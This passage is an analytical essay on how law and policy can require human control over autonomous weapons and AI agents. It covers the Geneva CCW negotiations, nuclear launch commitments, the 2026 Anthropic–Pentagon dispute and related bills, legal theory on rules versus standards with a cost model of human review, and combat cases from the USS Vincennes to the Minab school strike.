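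The last row explains why some campaigners prefer the vaguer phrase. "Meaningful" gives them grounds to object to nominal approval.

### The text negotiated in Geneva

A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement under the CCW on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, set a judgment standard by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should meet this standard by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that either people can deactivate it in time or it can disable or destroy itself.

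The measures describe an officer who sets a weapon's limits and lets it work within them. They limit the number of autonomous engagements, which would be unnecessary if a human had to approve each engagement, since none would then be autonomous.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The word "capable" makes the definition broad. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that sensors and analysis software might count as parts of the weapon merely because they can feed into an attack, and states might then have to put them through legal review.

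On the day of adoption, the chair recorded a further understanding, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects its own targets from a category falls within the definition. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction, so the experts face the same problem when a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

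The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers a session on 3 September in which the chair said some delegations would not accept "shall" in the draft because it sounded like a treaty. But "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so he deleted the paragraph. Austria regretted losing its provisions on manufacturing. The chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening, so the public record shows little about which concessions each delegation made.

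The final text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes this but notes that the drafters removed references to design and development, ethics, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for these cuts. Some of them directly affect human control. An officer who sets limits for a weapon controls the result only if she can predict how it will behave within them, and the ICRC had called the requirements of predictability and reliability essential for that reason.

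Before joining the consensus, Türkiye's delegate said that the remaining references to control and judgment created no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". She added that weapons could still perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Türkiye's interpretation does not bind other countries, but a government that wants human approval of every attack would find little in the text to cite against that interpretation.

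The report then went to the CCW's review conference in November. Support for a treaty had grown by then. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating one, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

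The convention works by consensus, however, so a majority could not decide the outcome. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. Countries have two years to suggest regulations, which may be binding or optional. The September text is therefore the most detailed wording that these states have agreed on. It sets a judgment standard and is not law.

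### Nuclear launch

Governments have been much more willing to accept a fixed rule for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither commitment is a treaty, and nobody can inspect another country's command system to check compliance.

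American law is weaker than these statements suggest. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This policy statement does not prohibit anything by itself.

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select targets for one. The sponsors defined that phrase as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use, which made it close to an approval rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 draft does not use the phrase and instead forbids the use of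 AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

A rule requiring human approval of nuclear launches is easier to accept than one for drone strikes because a launch is easy to recognise and nobody makes the decision thousands of times a day. In the United States, a president already has to give the order, so the rule takes away no capability that the armed forces now use. As with drones, time may be short, and a president might have only minutes to decide if enemy missiles were already in flight. Governments accept the delay that human approval adds because a mistaken launch could kill millions.

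The committee's prohibition would allow a nuclear strike even if an AI warning system had wrongly reported an attack and recommended the targets for a counterattack, as long as the president gave the order. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would close part of this gap by banning the use of AI for nuclear targeting, but the Arms Control Association notes that the committee left this ban out. The 2022 promise covers more of the problem because it extends to actions that inform the decision, but it is not law.

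### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was over a fixed limit in a contract. American forces were already using Claude, and they used it in the January operation that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "any lawful use".

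Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused those terms on 26 February. He argued that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person in the loop. But he also said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that the company had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds, by contrast, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Both positions support the same restriction today, but only the ICRC's would still support it if the weapons became reliable.

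The Pentagon mainly argued that Congress and the government decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Officials added that they had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But even a restriction the department never meant to breach would give Anthropic a say in unclear cases. For example, the company and the Pentagon could disagree in the middle of a battle about whether a drone hunting the scattered tanks one by one had become fully autonomous.

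On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a firm's products out of military contracts. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

The agreement, as OpenAI published it, bars the use of the company's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause does not either. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force at signing, so a later, looser edition of the directive would not weaken the restriction. It also pointed to a practical barrier, that its models would run in the cloud and not on the weapons. This would make it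 hard to build a model into a drone that flies out of contact, though a drone with a working data link could still receive instructions from one.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March 2026. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different statute. These early rulings concerned how the government may treat a company that refuses its terms. They did not give suppliers a right to impose limits on customers, and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

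### The bills of 2026

A limit that disappears when the customer changes supplier is a weak safeguard, and several Democrats in Congress tried to replace it with a statute. Their bills differ in what they require a person to do.

Senator Elissa Slotkin presented her proposal as a bar on using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. Of these proposals, hers is the closest to an approval rule. Its strictness would depend on whether an officer could authorise a whole mission or had to authorise each engagement separately. Senator Adam Schiff said in March that he wanted to write the limits from the Anthropic dispute into law, which suggests a similar aim. Gillibrand's ban is stricter but narrower, since it would reserve the choice of nuclear targets for people and does not cover conventional attacks.

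Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam chose a judgment standard. The committee's draft, which draws on their bill, requires weapons to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe Kelly's provision as a way to stop people from being removed from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. But a commander can be responsible for an attack she did not individually approve, so the wording keeps people in the chain without specifying which steps they must carry out.

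The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Although the bill contained his provision, Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and what he saw as a lack of transparency.

### Objections to the rule, and the replies

Opponents of an approval rule most often cite missile defence, where a crew may not have time to approve each shot. This objection defeats a rule without exceptions, but drafters can exempt missile defence. The ICRC's list of permissible targets includes missiles, and the Pentagon's senior review already exempts supervised defensive systems that target objects rather than people. Anthropic said that every version of the contract wording it offered would have allowed missile defence. The exception is fairly easy to police because an incoming missile carries no people and does not look like a civilian building.

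The United States argues more broadly, as the Lieber Institute explains it, that a rigid approval requirement could keep operators in "constant manual mode" and slow their response to any fast-moving threat. This argument is stronger for a swarm of attacking speedboats, which have people aboard who might turn out to be fishermen. Yet the institute illustrates American policy with an operator on a destroyer in the Red Sea who must exercise judgment before authorising an attack on a suspect vessel. If sailors can do that with a hostile ship nearby, the argument from speed supports particular exceptions better than having no rule.

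Lost communications are a harder problem, because an enemy who jams the radio link can stop a weapon that needs permission to fire. Jammers can also cost far less than the aircraft they defeat. An operator can approve a particular target before the drone loses contact, which works for a bridge or a parked launcher but not for a launcher that nobody has found yet. Engineers can also use links that are harder to jam, such as the fibre-optic cables that drones trail in Ukraine, although a cable limits how far the drone can fly.

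Supporters of an approval rule have to accept that some attacks will fail, or not happen, because the communications link is down. The Geneva drafters avoided this problem by relying on limits of area and time, and on mechanisms that let a weapon disable or destroy itself. An officer can set these before launch, and they work without a radio link. They would stop a drone that has lost contact from searching for targets indefinitely, but not from attacking the wrong vehicle inside the permitted area. Whether that risk is tolerable depends largely on who else is there, so the same autonomous search seems more defensible over open sea than over a suburb.

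The United States also argues that a fixed rule would handicap the countries that obey it against enemies who do not. That handicap could lose an army a battle, and a treaty without Russia, China or the United States would leave the largest arsenals unregulated. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China's commitment to human control as rhetorical and open to wide interpretation. Even if China signed, its compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for approval.

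The usual reply is that armies already obey rules their enemies break, including the ban on attacking civilians, for their own reasons. A person who checks a target can also save friendly troops. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build autonomous weapons. No treaty would bind such groups directly, but if states regulated production and trade, the groups would have fewer military-grade systems to buy or steal. An approval rule for soldiers would do little by itself to reduce that supply.

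## What legal theory says about choosing a rule or a standard

The governments that argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva were repeating, with higher stakes, an old dispute about how exact a law should be. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, analyzed the question in economic terms, and other legal scholars took up the approach. An exact law takes more work to write than a vague one and fits some cases badly, but people may spend years arguing about what a vague law requires.

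### Three ways to retire a pilot

American law once made pilots stop flying commercial planes at 60. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) compares this rule with two alternatives. One bars any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The other is a set of tables listing every disqualifying combination of factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight.

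Diver asked whether readers would agree on what the words mean, how easily they could apply them, and whether the results would match the lawmaker's aim. The age rule is easy to understand, but an airline that follows it grounds healthy 61-year-olds and may keep an unfit pilot of 58. The "unreasonable risk" standard seems closer to the aim, but one official may ground a pilot whom another would pass. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but applying them would take a lot of testing and looking up.

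Adding a list of factors such as age, alertness and skill to a vague standard helps little unless the drafter also explains how much each one counts. So if the Pentagon published guidance on what "appropriate" means, worked examples would matter more than a list of factors.

Diver also sketched a way to measure the differences. A researcher gives people hypothetical cases, then records how often they agree with each other, how often they agree with the rulemaker, and how long they take. The Pentagon could test its own phrase this way by asking fifty officers to apply it to the same twenty hypothetical missions.

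The best wording depends on the subject. Agencies with many cases tend to prefer clear rules because arguing over each case is expensive. Of four agencies that Diver studied, the one responsible for mine safety had the most cases and the clearest penalty rules. The risk of serious mistakes instead favours flexible or very detailed laws. Staff whom an agency selects, trains and supervises can work with vaguer instructions than the public can, which favours judgment standards for armies more than for civilian users of AI agents. But Diver noted that inspectors who work far from their supervisors need detailed written guidance. A drone crew with a poor radio link might need it too.

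Vague wording also appeals to large groups because members can accept a phrase without agreeing on what it means. The Geneva experts needed consensus, so by Diver's analysis they were likely to choose a phrase like "context-appropriate human judgement and control" whatever its merits.

Officials who defend vague wording usually say that cases vary too much for precise wording, as the US government does about "appropriate". The immigration service, which had wide discretion over which temporary visitors could become permanent residents, gave Diver the same defence. One official argued that human activity keeps producing new factors to consider. Diver replied that the service could have written down most of its reasons for granting or refusing applications. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, also generally favours precise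 rules and had urged the service to make its policy clearer.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, defined a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it gives the wrong answer. A minimum driving age of sixteen bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully and permits some seventeen-year-olds who drive recklessly. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule, applied literally, excludes a guide dog but does not exclude a bear.

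Approval rules also cover both too much and too little. If a company must have a person approve each payment its AI agent makes, that person has to review even a €4 parking charge. But she won't see the agent change a supplier's stored bank details, because that isn't a payment, and the next month's transfers could go to a thief.

Schauer still defended rules, because people who depart from a rule to correct its errors make errors too. As an illustration, officials who follow a crude rule might make six mistakes in a thousand decisions, while officials free to do what seems best each time might make ten. An official who departs from the rule thinks each departure is sensible, and may underestimate how often she is wrong. In other cases the officials with discretion could make fewer mistakes, so the case for a rule depends on who would otherwise decide and how well they would do it.

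Schauer thought American law mostly works by presumption. Officials follow a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to, and they look only briefly for one. He singled out the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on interpreting statutes as the best recent defence of a looser approach, but he thought many writers who favour such an approach treated it as inevitable when it suits only some institutions. A presumption in favour of human approval could also work for weapons, but lawmakers would have to decide who may declare an exception.

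### How frequency changes the choice

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the cost of deciding what a law requires before people act with the cost of deciding it afterward. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, or pay a lawyer to predict it, until a court rules.

A rule costs more to write than a standard because the lawmaker has to study situations that may never arise, but she does this only once. Suppose a detailed rule on when landlords may keep a deposit costs €100,000 to write and €10 to apply to each dispute, while a standard that allows "reasonable deductions" costs €10,000 to write and €100 per dispute. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than a thousand disputes.

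The saving also depends on the disputes being alike. If they are of fifty kinds, the lawmaker must either write fifty provisions, most of which will rarely apply, or accept one crude rule that often gives the wrong result. The advantage of a rule therefore grows as the conduct becomes more frequent and uniform. A rule may also change behaviour more than a standard does, because people can more easily find out what it requires before they act.

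Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Lawmakers can draw very fine distinctions in advance, and courts can apply a standard crudely even when its vague wording leaves room for detail. When a rule covers too much or too little, it may just be too simple, and a more detailed rule could fix the problem. Courts can also turn a standard into something like a rule by publishing their decisions, because people can then look up cases like their own. The Pentagon keeps its weapon reviews secret, so people can't use them this way.

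### Why approval rules are different

Kaplow's argument for using rules when the same situation recurs often assumes that the lawmaker has already worked out what to allow. An AI agent may make the same sort of payment thousands of times, so his argument seems to favour a rule here. But the rule "a person must approve each payment" is quick to write only because it leaves open which payments are good, and the approver has to work that out every time.

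Schauer distinguishes rules that settle an outcome from rules that settle who decides. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving over 55 miles per hour only has to measure speeds, while an officer told to "keep the peace" has to decide for herself what to do. An approval rule settles who decides, but it leaves the approver with about as much discretion as the officer keeping the peace.

An approval rule is easy to write and fairly easy to inspect, since an auditor can look for a name beside each payment. But it takes human time at every decision, so it becomes less suitable as decisions become more frequent. A rule that the agent may pay only suppliers on a fixed list fits Kaplow's argument that rules suit frequent decisions well, because software can apply it a million times with almost no extra work.

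The people who write AI oversight laws rarely pay for the human approvers those laws require. Diver warned that rulemakers tend to neglect costs that fall on others, and he thought this might explain why safety regulators so often choose rigid rules. A human approval rule should tempt such rulemakers even more than most rigid rules would, because it is also easy to draft.

### The cost of reviewing everything

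Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, two of which are harmful. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action needs 8.3 hours without a break. If she catches half the harmful actions, one a day gets through. If she instead reviews only the 20 actions that the company classes as irreversible, at five minutes each, she needs 100 minutes.

The total cost of either scheme is the expected harm that she fails to catch plus the cost of her time. Let *D* be the daily harm if nobody reviews anything, *a* the share she catches when she reviews everything, and *b* the share she catches among the actions she reviews slowly. Let *s* be the share of all harm that lies in the irreversible actions. At €60 an hour, or €1 a minute, the daily costs in euros are:

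- Reviewing everything: *D* × (1 − *a*) + 500
- Reviewing irreversible actions only: *D* × (1 − *s* × *b*) + 100

The table assumes that each harmful action costs €1,000 if it gets through, so *D* is €2,000. It also assumes that five minutes is long enough to catch 90% of the harm among the actions she examines.

| Scheme | Uncaught harm | Reviewing time | Total per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
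| No review | €2,000 | €0 | €2,000 |
| Everything, 10% caught | €1,800 | €500 | €2,300 |
| Everything, 50% caught | €1,000 | €500 | €1,500 |
| Everything, 80% caught | €400 | €500 | €900 |
| Irreversible only, all harm there | €200 | €100 | €300 |
| Irreversible only, half the harm there | €1,100 | €100 | €1,200 |
| Irreversible only, no harm there | €2,000 | €100 | €2,100 |

If all the harm comes from irreversible actions, the selective scheme is much better. If half does, reviewing everything is better only when the reviewer catches more than 65% of harmful actions. If none does, the selective scheme wastes €100, and reviewing everything is better than the selective scheme when the reviewer catches more than a fifth of harmful actions, and better than no review when she catches more than a quarter.

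Higher stakes favour the full scheme, because the cost of the reviewer's time becomes small relative to the cost of the harm. If each harmful action costs €100,000 and half the harm lies in each class, reviewing everything at a 50% catch rate costs €100,500 a day, compared with €110,100 for the selective scheme. At €1,000 per action, the selective scheme cost less.

The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and it would probably fall as the workload grows, because she is likely to be less alert on her nine-hundredth action of the day than on her ninth. The model also leaves out harmless actions that she stops by mistake. If she wrongly refuses 1 in 100 of them, she blocks about ten a day under the full scheme and one every five days under the selective one.

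The hardest number to know in advance is *s*. Only 2% of the agent's actions are irreversible, so if reversible and irreversible actions were equally likely to be harmful, she would see a harmful irreversible one about every 25 days. For half the total harm to come from irreversible actions, each irreversible mistake would have to do 49 times as much harm as a reversible one. That is plausible if the irreversible actions are large transfers and the reversible ones are calendar entries, but less so if the reversible ones include changing bank details or sharing a folder of customer records. The company can undo either of those with a click, but this prevents harm only if someone notices the mistake before a thief exploits it.

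A quick precaution is to check some of the reversible actions at random. If the reviewer spends another 100 minutes checking 200 of them, she will catch about a tenth of the harm in that class, assuming she still catches half of the harm she reviews. If both daily harmful actions were classified as reversible, she will find one about every five days, so the company should realise within a few weeks that its classification is wrong.

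Both schemes are approval rules, one broad and one narrow. A judgment standard would let the company choose either one or something else, and change its choice when it learned more. That freedom is valuable if the company wants to minimize total cost, including harm to other people.

### Who pays and who checks

A company that pays for the reviewers but bears only part of the harm may not want selective review. In the case where half the harm lies in irreversible actions, assume the company bears a tenth of the harm that gets through, while customers and strangers bear the rest. It then loses €200 a day with no review and €210 with selective review (€110 in harm plus €100 of reviewing time). The company saves €10 a day by reviewing nothing, although selective review would reduce the total cost by €800. If the company also decides what counts as "appropriate" oversight, it has a reason to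 conclude that none is needed, and its managers may sincerely believe it.

Schauer argued that if an institution may set a rule aside whenever it thinks doing so would better serve the rule's purpose, then it is not a rule for that institution. In his example, a police officer concludes, perhaps correctly, that an unauthorised wiretap would prevent serious crimes, but Schauer would still not let her revise the law on wiretaps. A judgment standard without outside review gives the regulated body a similar power from the start.

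In the example, selective review becomes worthwhile for the company once it expects to bear more than about 11% of the harm, whether through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A court could therefore be a sufficient outside check even if it caught only some bad oversight, provided the penalties were large.

Companies may have another reason to like vague standards. Diver argued that American television stations benefited from unclear licensing criteria, because challengers had to spend about $250,000 preparing a bid for a licence in a large market without being able to predict whether they would win. There were only 17 contested hearings between 1961 and 1978. A large AI developer with a legal department could benefit in the same way from an oversight standard that a small competitor can't interpret.

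Approval rules are easier for an outsider to enforce, which is why Diver expected clear rules to increase compliance. But an auditor can see only whether someone approved an action, not how carefully they reviewed it. If the reviewer approves all 1,000 actions at one second each, the company spends €17 on her time instead of €500, and its records look the same. She catches almost nothing, so the public is hardly safer than with no review. An investigator may also later believe that a person examined the action that went wrong.

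Kaplow (1997), in the encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules*, pointed out that people devise complicated schemes to get around simple legal commands. A company can get around a human approval rule without such a scheme by having someone approve in name only. But if the rule applies only above some amount, the company could also have its AI agent split one large payment into several small ones.

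### Predictions to test

If the argument about self-judging is right, organisations that apply a judgment standard to themselves will rarely find their own oversight inadequate, while courts or outside inspectors will more often find similar arrangements inadequate. If internal reviewers reject about as many systems as outsiders do, the worry is exaggerated, but secret reviews can't provide evidence either way.

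The theory of nominal approval predicts that a person who receives more requests will spend less time on each and approve nearly all of them, even when the share of bad requests stays the same. Logs can show whether review times fall. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since a perfect reviewer of the agent described above would approve 998 out of 1,000 actions. Only experiments with planted errors can show what a reviewer misses. If people still catch 80% of those errors after hours of quick decisions, broad approval rules are more useful than this theory suggests.

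Incident reports can show how much harm comes from actions that nobody had marked as risky. If most of it does, narrow approval rules will not be enough unless someone also checks the actions they don't cover.

In combat, the approver often sees only what the machine shows her. Her approval will then probably add delay but correct few mistakes. She will probably correct more when she has a second source of information and enough time to use it.

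## The record from combat

An approver who sees only what a machine shows her is likely to catch few of its mistakes, and the best-documented combat cases mostly fit that prediction. People apparently approved most of the attacks that investigators and reporters have examined closely, from the Persian Gulf in 1988 to the war with Iran in 2026, and they usually relied on bad information. In the main exception, a missile battery shot down an American jet in 2003, apparently without anyone giving a separate order to fire.

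### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. About seven minutes after take-off the crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

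Captain Will Rogers had to decide whether the aircraft was an attacking Iranian F-14. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crew members told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. One reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings, and Rogers let the aircraft come closer than he had first intended before he authorised the shot.

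The ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis had tracked it correctly, but the crew had misread the data. Fogarty's inquiry concluded that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, because the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit.

The displays made this easier. The large screens in the command centre did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read it off a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens. The International Civil Aviation Organization found in its own inquiry that American warships in the area could not monitor ordinary air traffic control frequencies, on which the crew might have heard the pilots talking to controllers.

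The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and judged it harmless. He wrote this knowing the outcome, but his account suggests that a crew could have reached the right answer in the time available. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, at a time when there was almost no AI.

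### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its crew can order each shot or set the system to fire automatically while they supervise. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, and the crews played different roles in the two cases.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and, according to the British inquiry, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

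The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the airmen, but the crew had a strong reason not to wait because they thought a missile was seconds away.

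Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person had to act before anything could fire. On 2 April, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a battery received a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer meant only to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. They killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet.

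In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually.

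The board recommended more operator involvement and control, changes to the software, displays and training, and better ways to identify friendly aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, doubted that more operator involvement and control could work alone. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are bad at watching an automatic system and stepping in when it errs, so a crew without real expertise has little control even if the procedures put it in charge.

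### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide whether to fire because they thought they were under attack. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly took less than a minute to decide whether to approve each strike, even though the people targeted posed no immediate threat to them.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to compile a list of suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. At its peak early in the war, the list held as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The officers said the army approved wide use of the list after the program proved right about 90% of the time in a check of several hundred names. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly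 to confirm that the person was a man.

At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. The check would reveal that a militant's wife had his phone, but not that a man merely shared a militant's name or had taken over his old phone. Abraham's sources described both kinds of error. They also said that the bombing of a house could come hours after an alert that the target had come home, and that officers did not always check again whether he was still there.

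The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts conflict on what the software did and on what people did with it. The similar details given by six officers are substantial evidence about their own units, but weaker evidence about the whole army. The military has not published records of review times, which could settle part of the dispute. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft describes the approvers as "laundering algorithmic decisions". That description is fair if the officers' account is right, because the approvals made each strike look like the result of an examination that hardly took place.

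### Maven before the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, the American system that has drawn most of the attention in 2026, gathers intelligence from many sources into one program and recommends targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Google was an early partner but left in 2018, and Palantir took over much of the work.

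An early strike shows how little a person can learn from a machine's detection before acting on it. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were on their way home from an olive press.

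The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge whether its passengers were fighters, during a raid and with most of the surveillance aircraft trained on the compound. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so there is no official account of what the commander knew.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but according to Just Security, several news outlets have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces probably responsible. Just Security also notes that footage and fragments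 from the area show Tomahawk missiles, which no other country in the war was known to operate.

The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Air Force Times cites Amnesty International's finding, from satellite images, that a wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. But Defense Intelligence Agency records still labelled the building as military, and staff apparently did not check the records adequately against newer images. Völkerrechtsblog notes that reports attributed this to the fast pace of the war's first phase.

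A US official said in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but the people who develop targets never learned of this. The Pentagon also keeps a "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, but cuts to its civilian protection office stopped that office's work on updating the list. A former branch chief there said the list was already well known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, so the cuts may have worsened an old problem.

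Reports differ on how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they saw as a common human one. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Maven also uses Anthropic's model Claude. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concluded from the early reporting that Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause.

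In October, Bloomberg published a report with a different emphasis, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school, among other sites, for attack, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, trusted its recommendations too much.

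These accounts are compatible. People left an old label in a database, Maven recommended the site, and other people accepted the recommendation. A list that analysts compiled by hand from the same records would have contained the same mistake, though slower work might have given someone a chance to notice it. The evidence therefore suggests that AI was probably involved in putting the school on the list. It does not show that AI caused the strike, and nobody has reported that software ordered it.

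### Who approved the strike, and what they could see

During the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. The military has not said who approved the strike, how long that person spent on it, or which images were on the screen.

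The general pace is better documented. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from Maven. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent looking at each one, because many people worked at the same time and planners could have prepared much of the list before the war. Bloomberg provides a more useful comparison, reporting that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes.

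Even a careful reviewer might have approved the school as a target. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones, which showed added walls and a separate entrance. Bloomberg's sources said that no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site beforehand.

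Minab differs from the Tornado case in the time available to decide, which matters for the law. The Patriot crew could not choose when to decide. At Minab the target was a building that had not moved, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. Military secrecy and surprise may have limited how many people could work on the list, but there is no sign that anyone had to identify this building within a minute. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the military failed in its legal duty to take all feasible precautions, and comparing two photographs seems to have been a feasible one.

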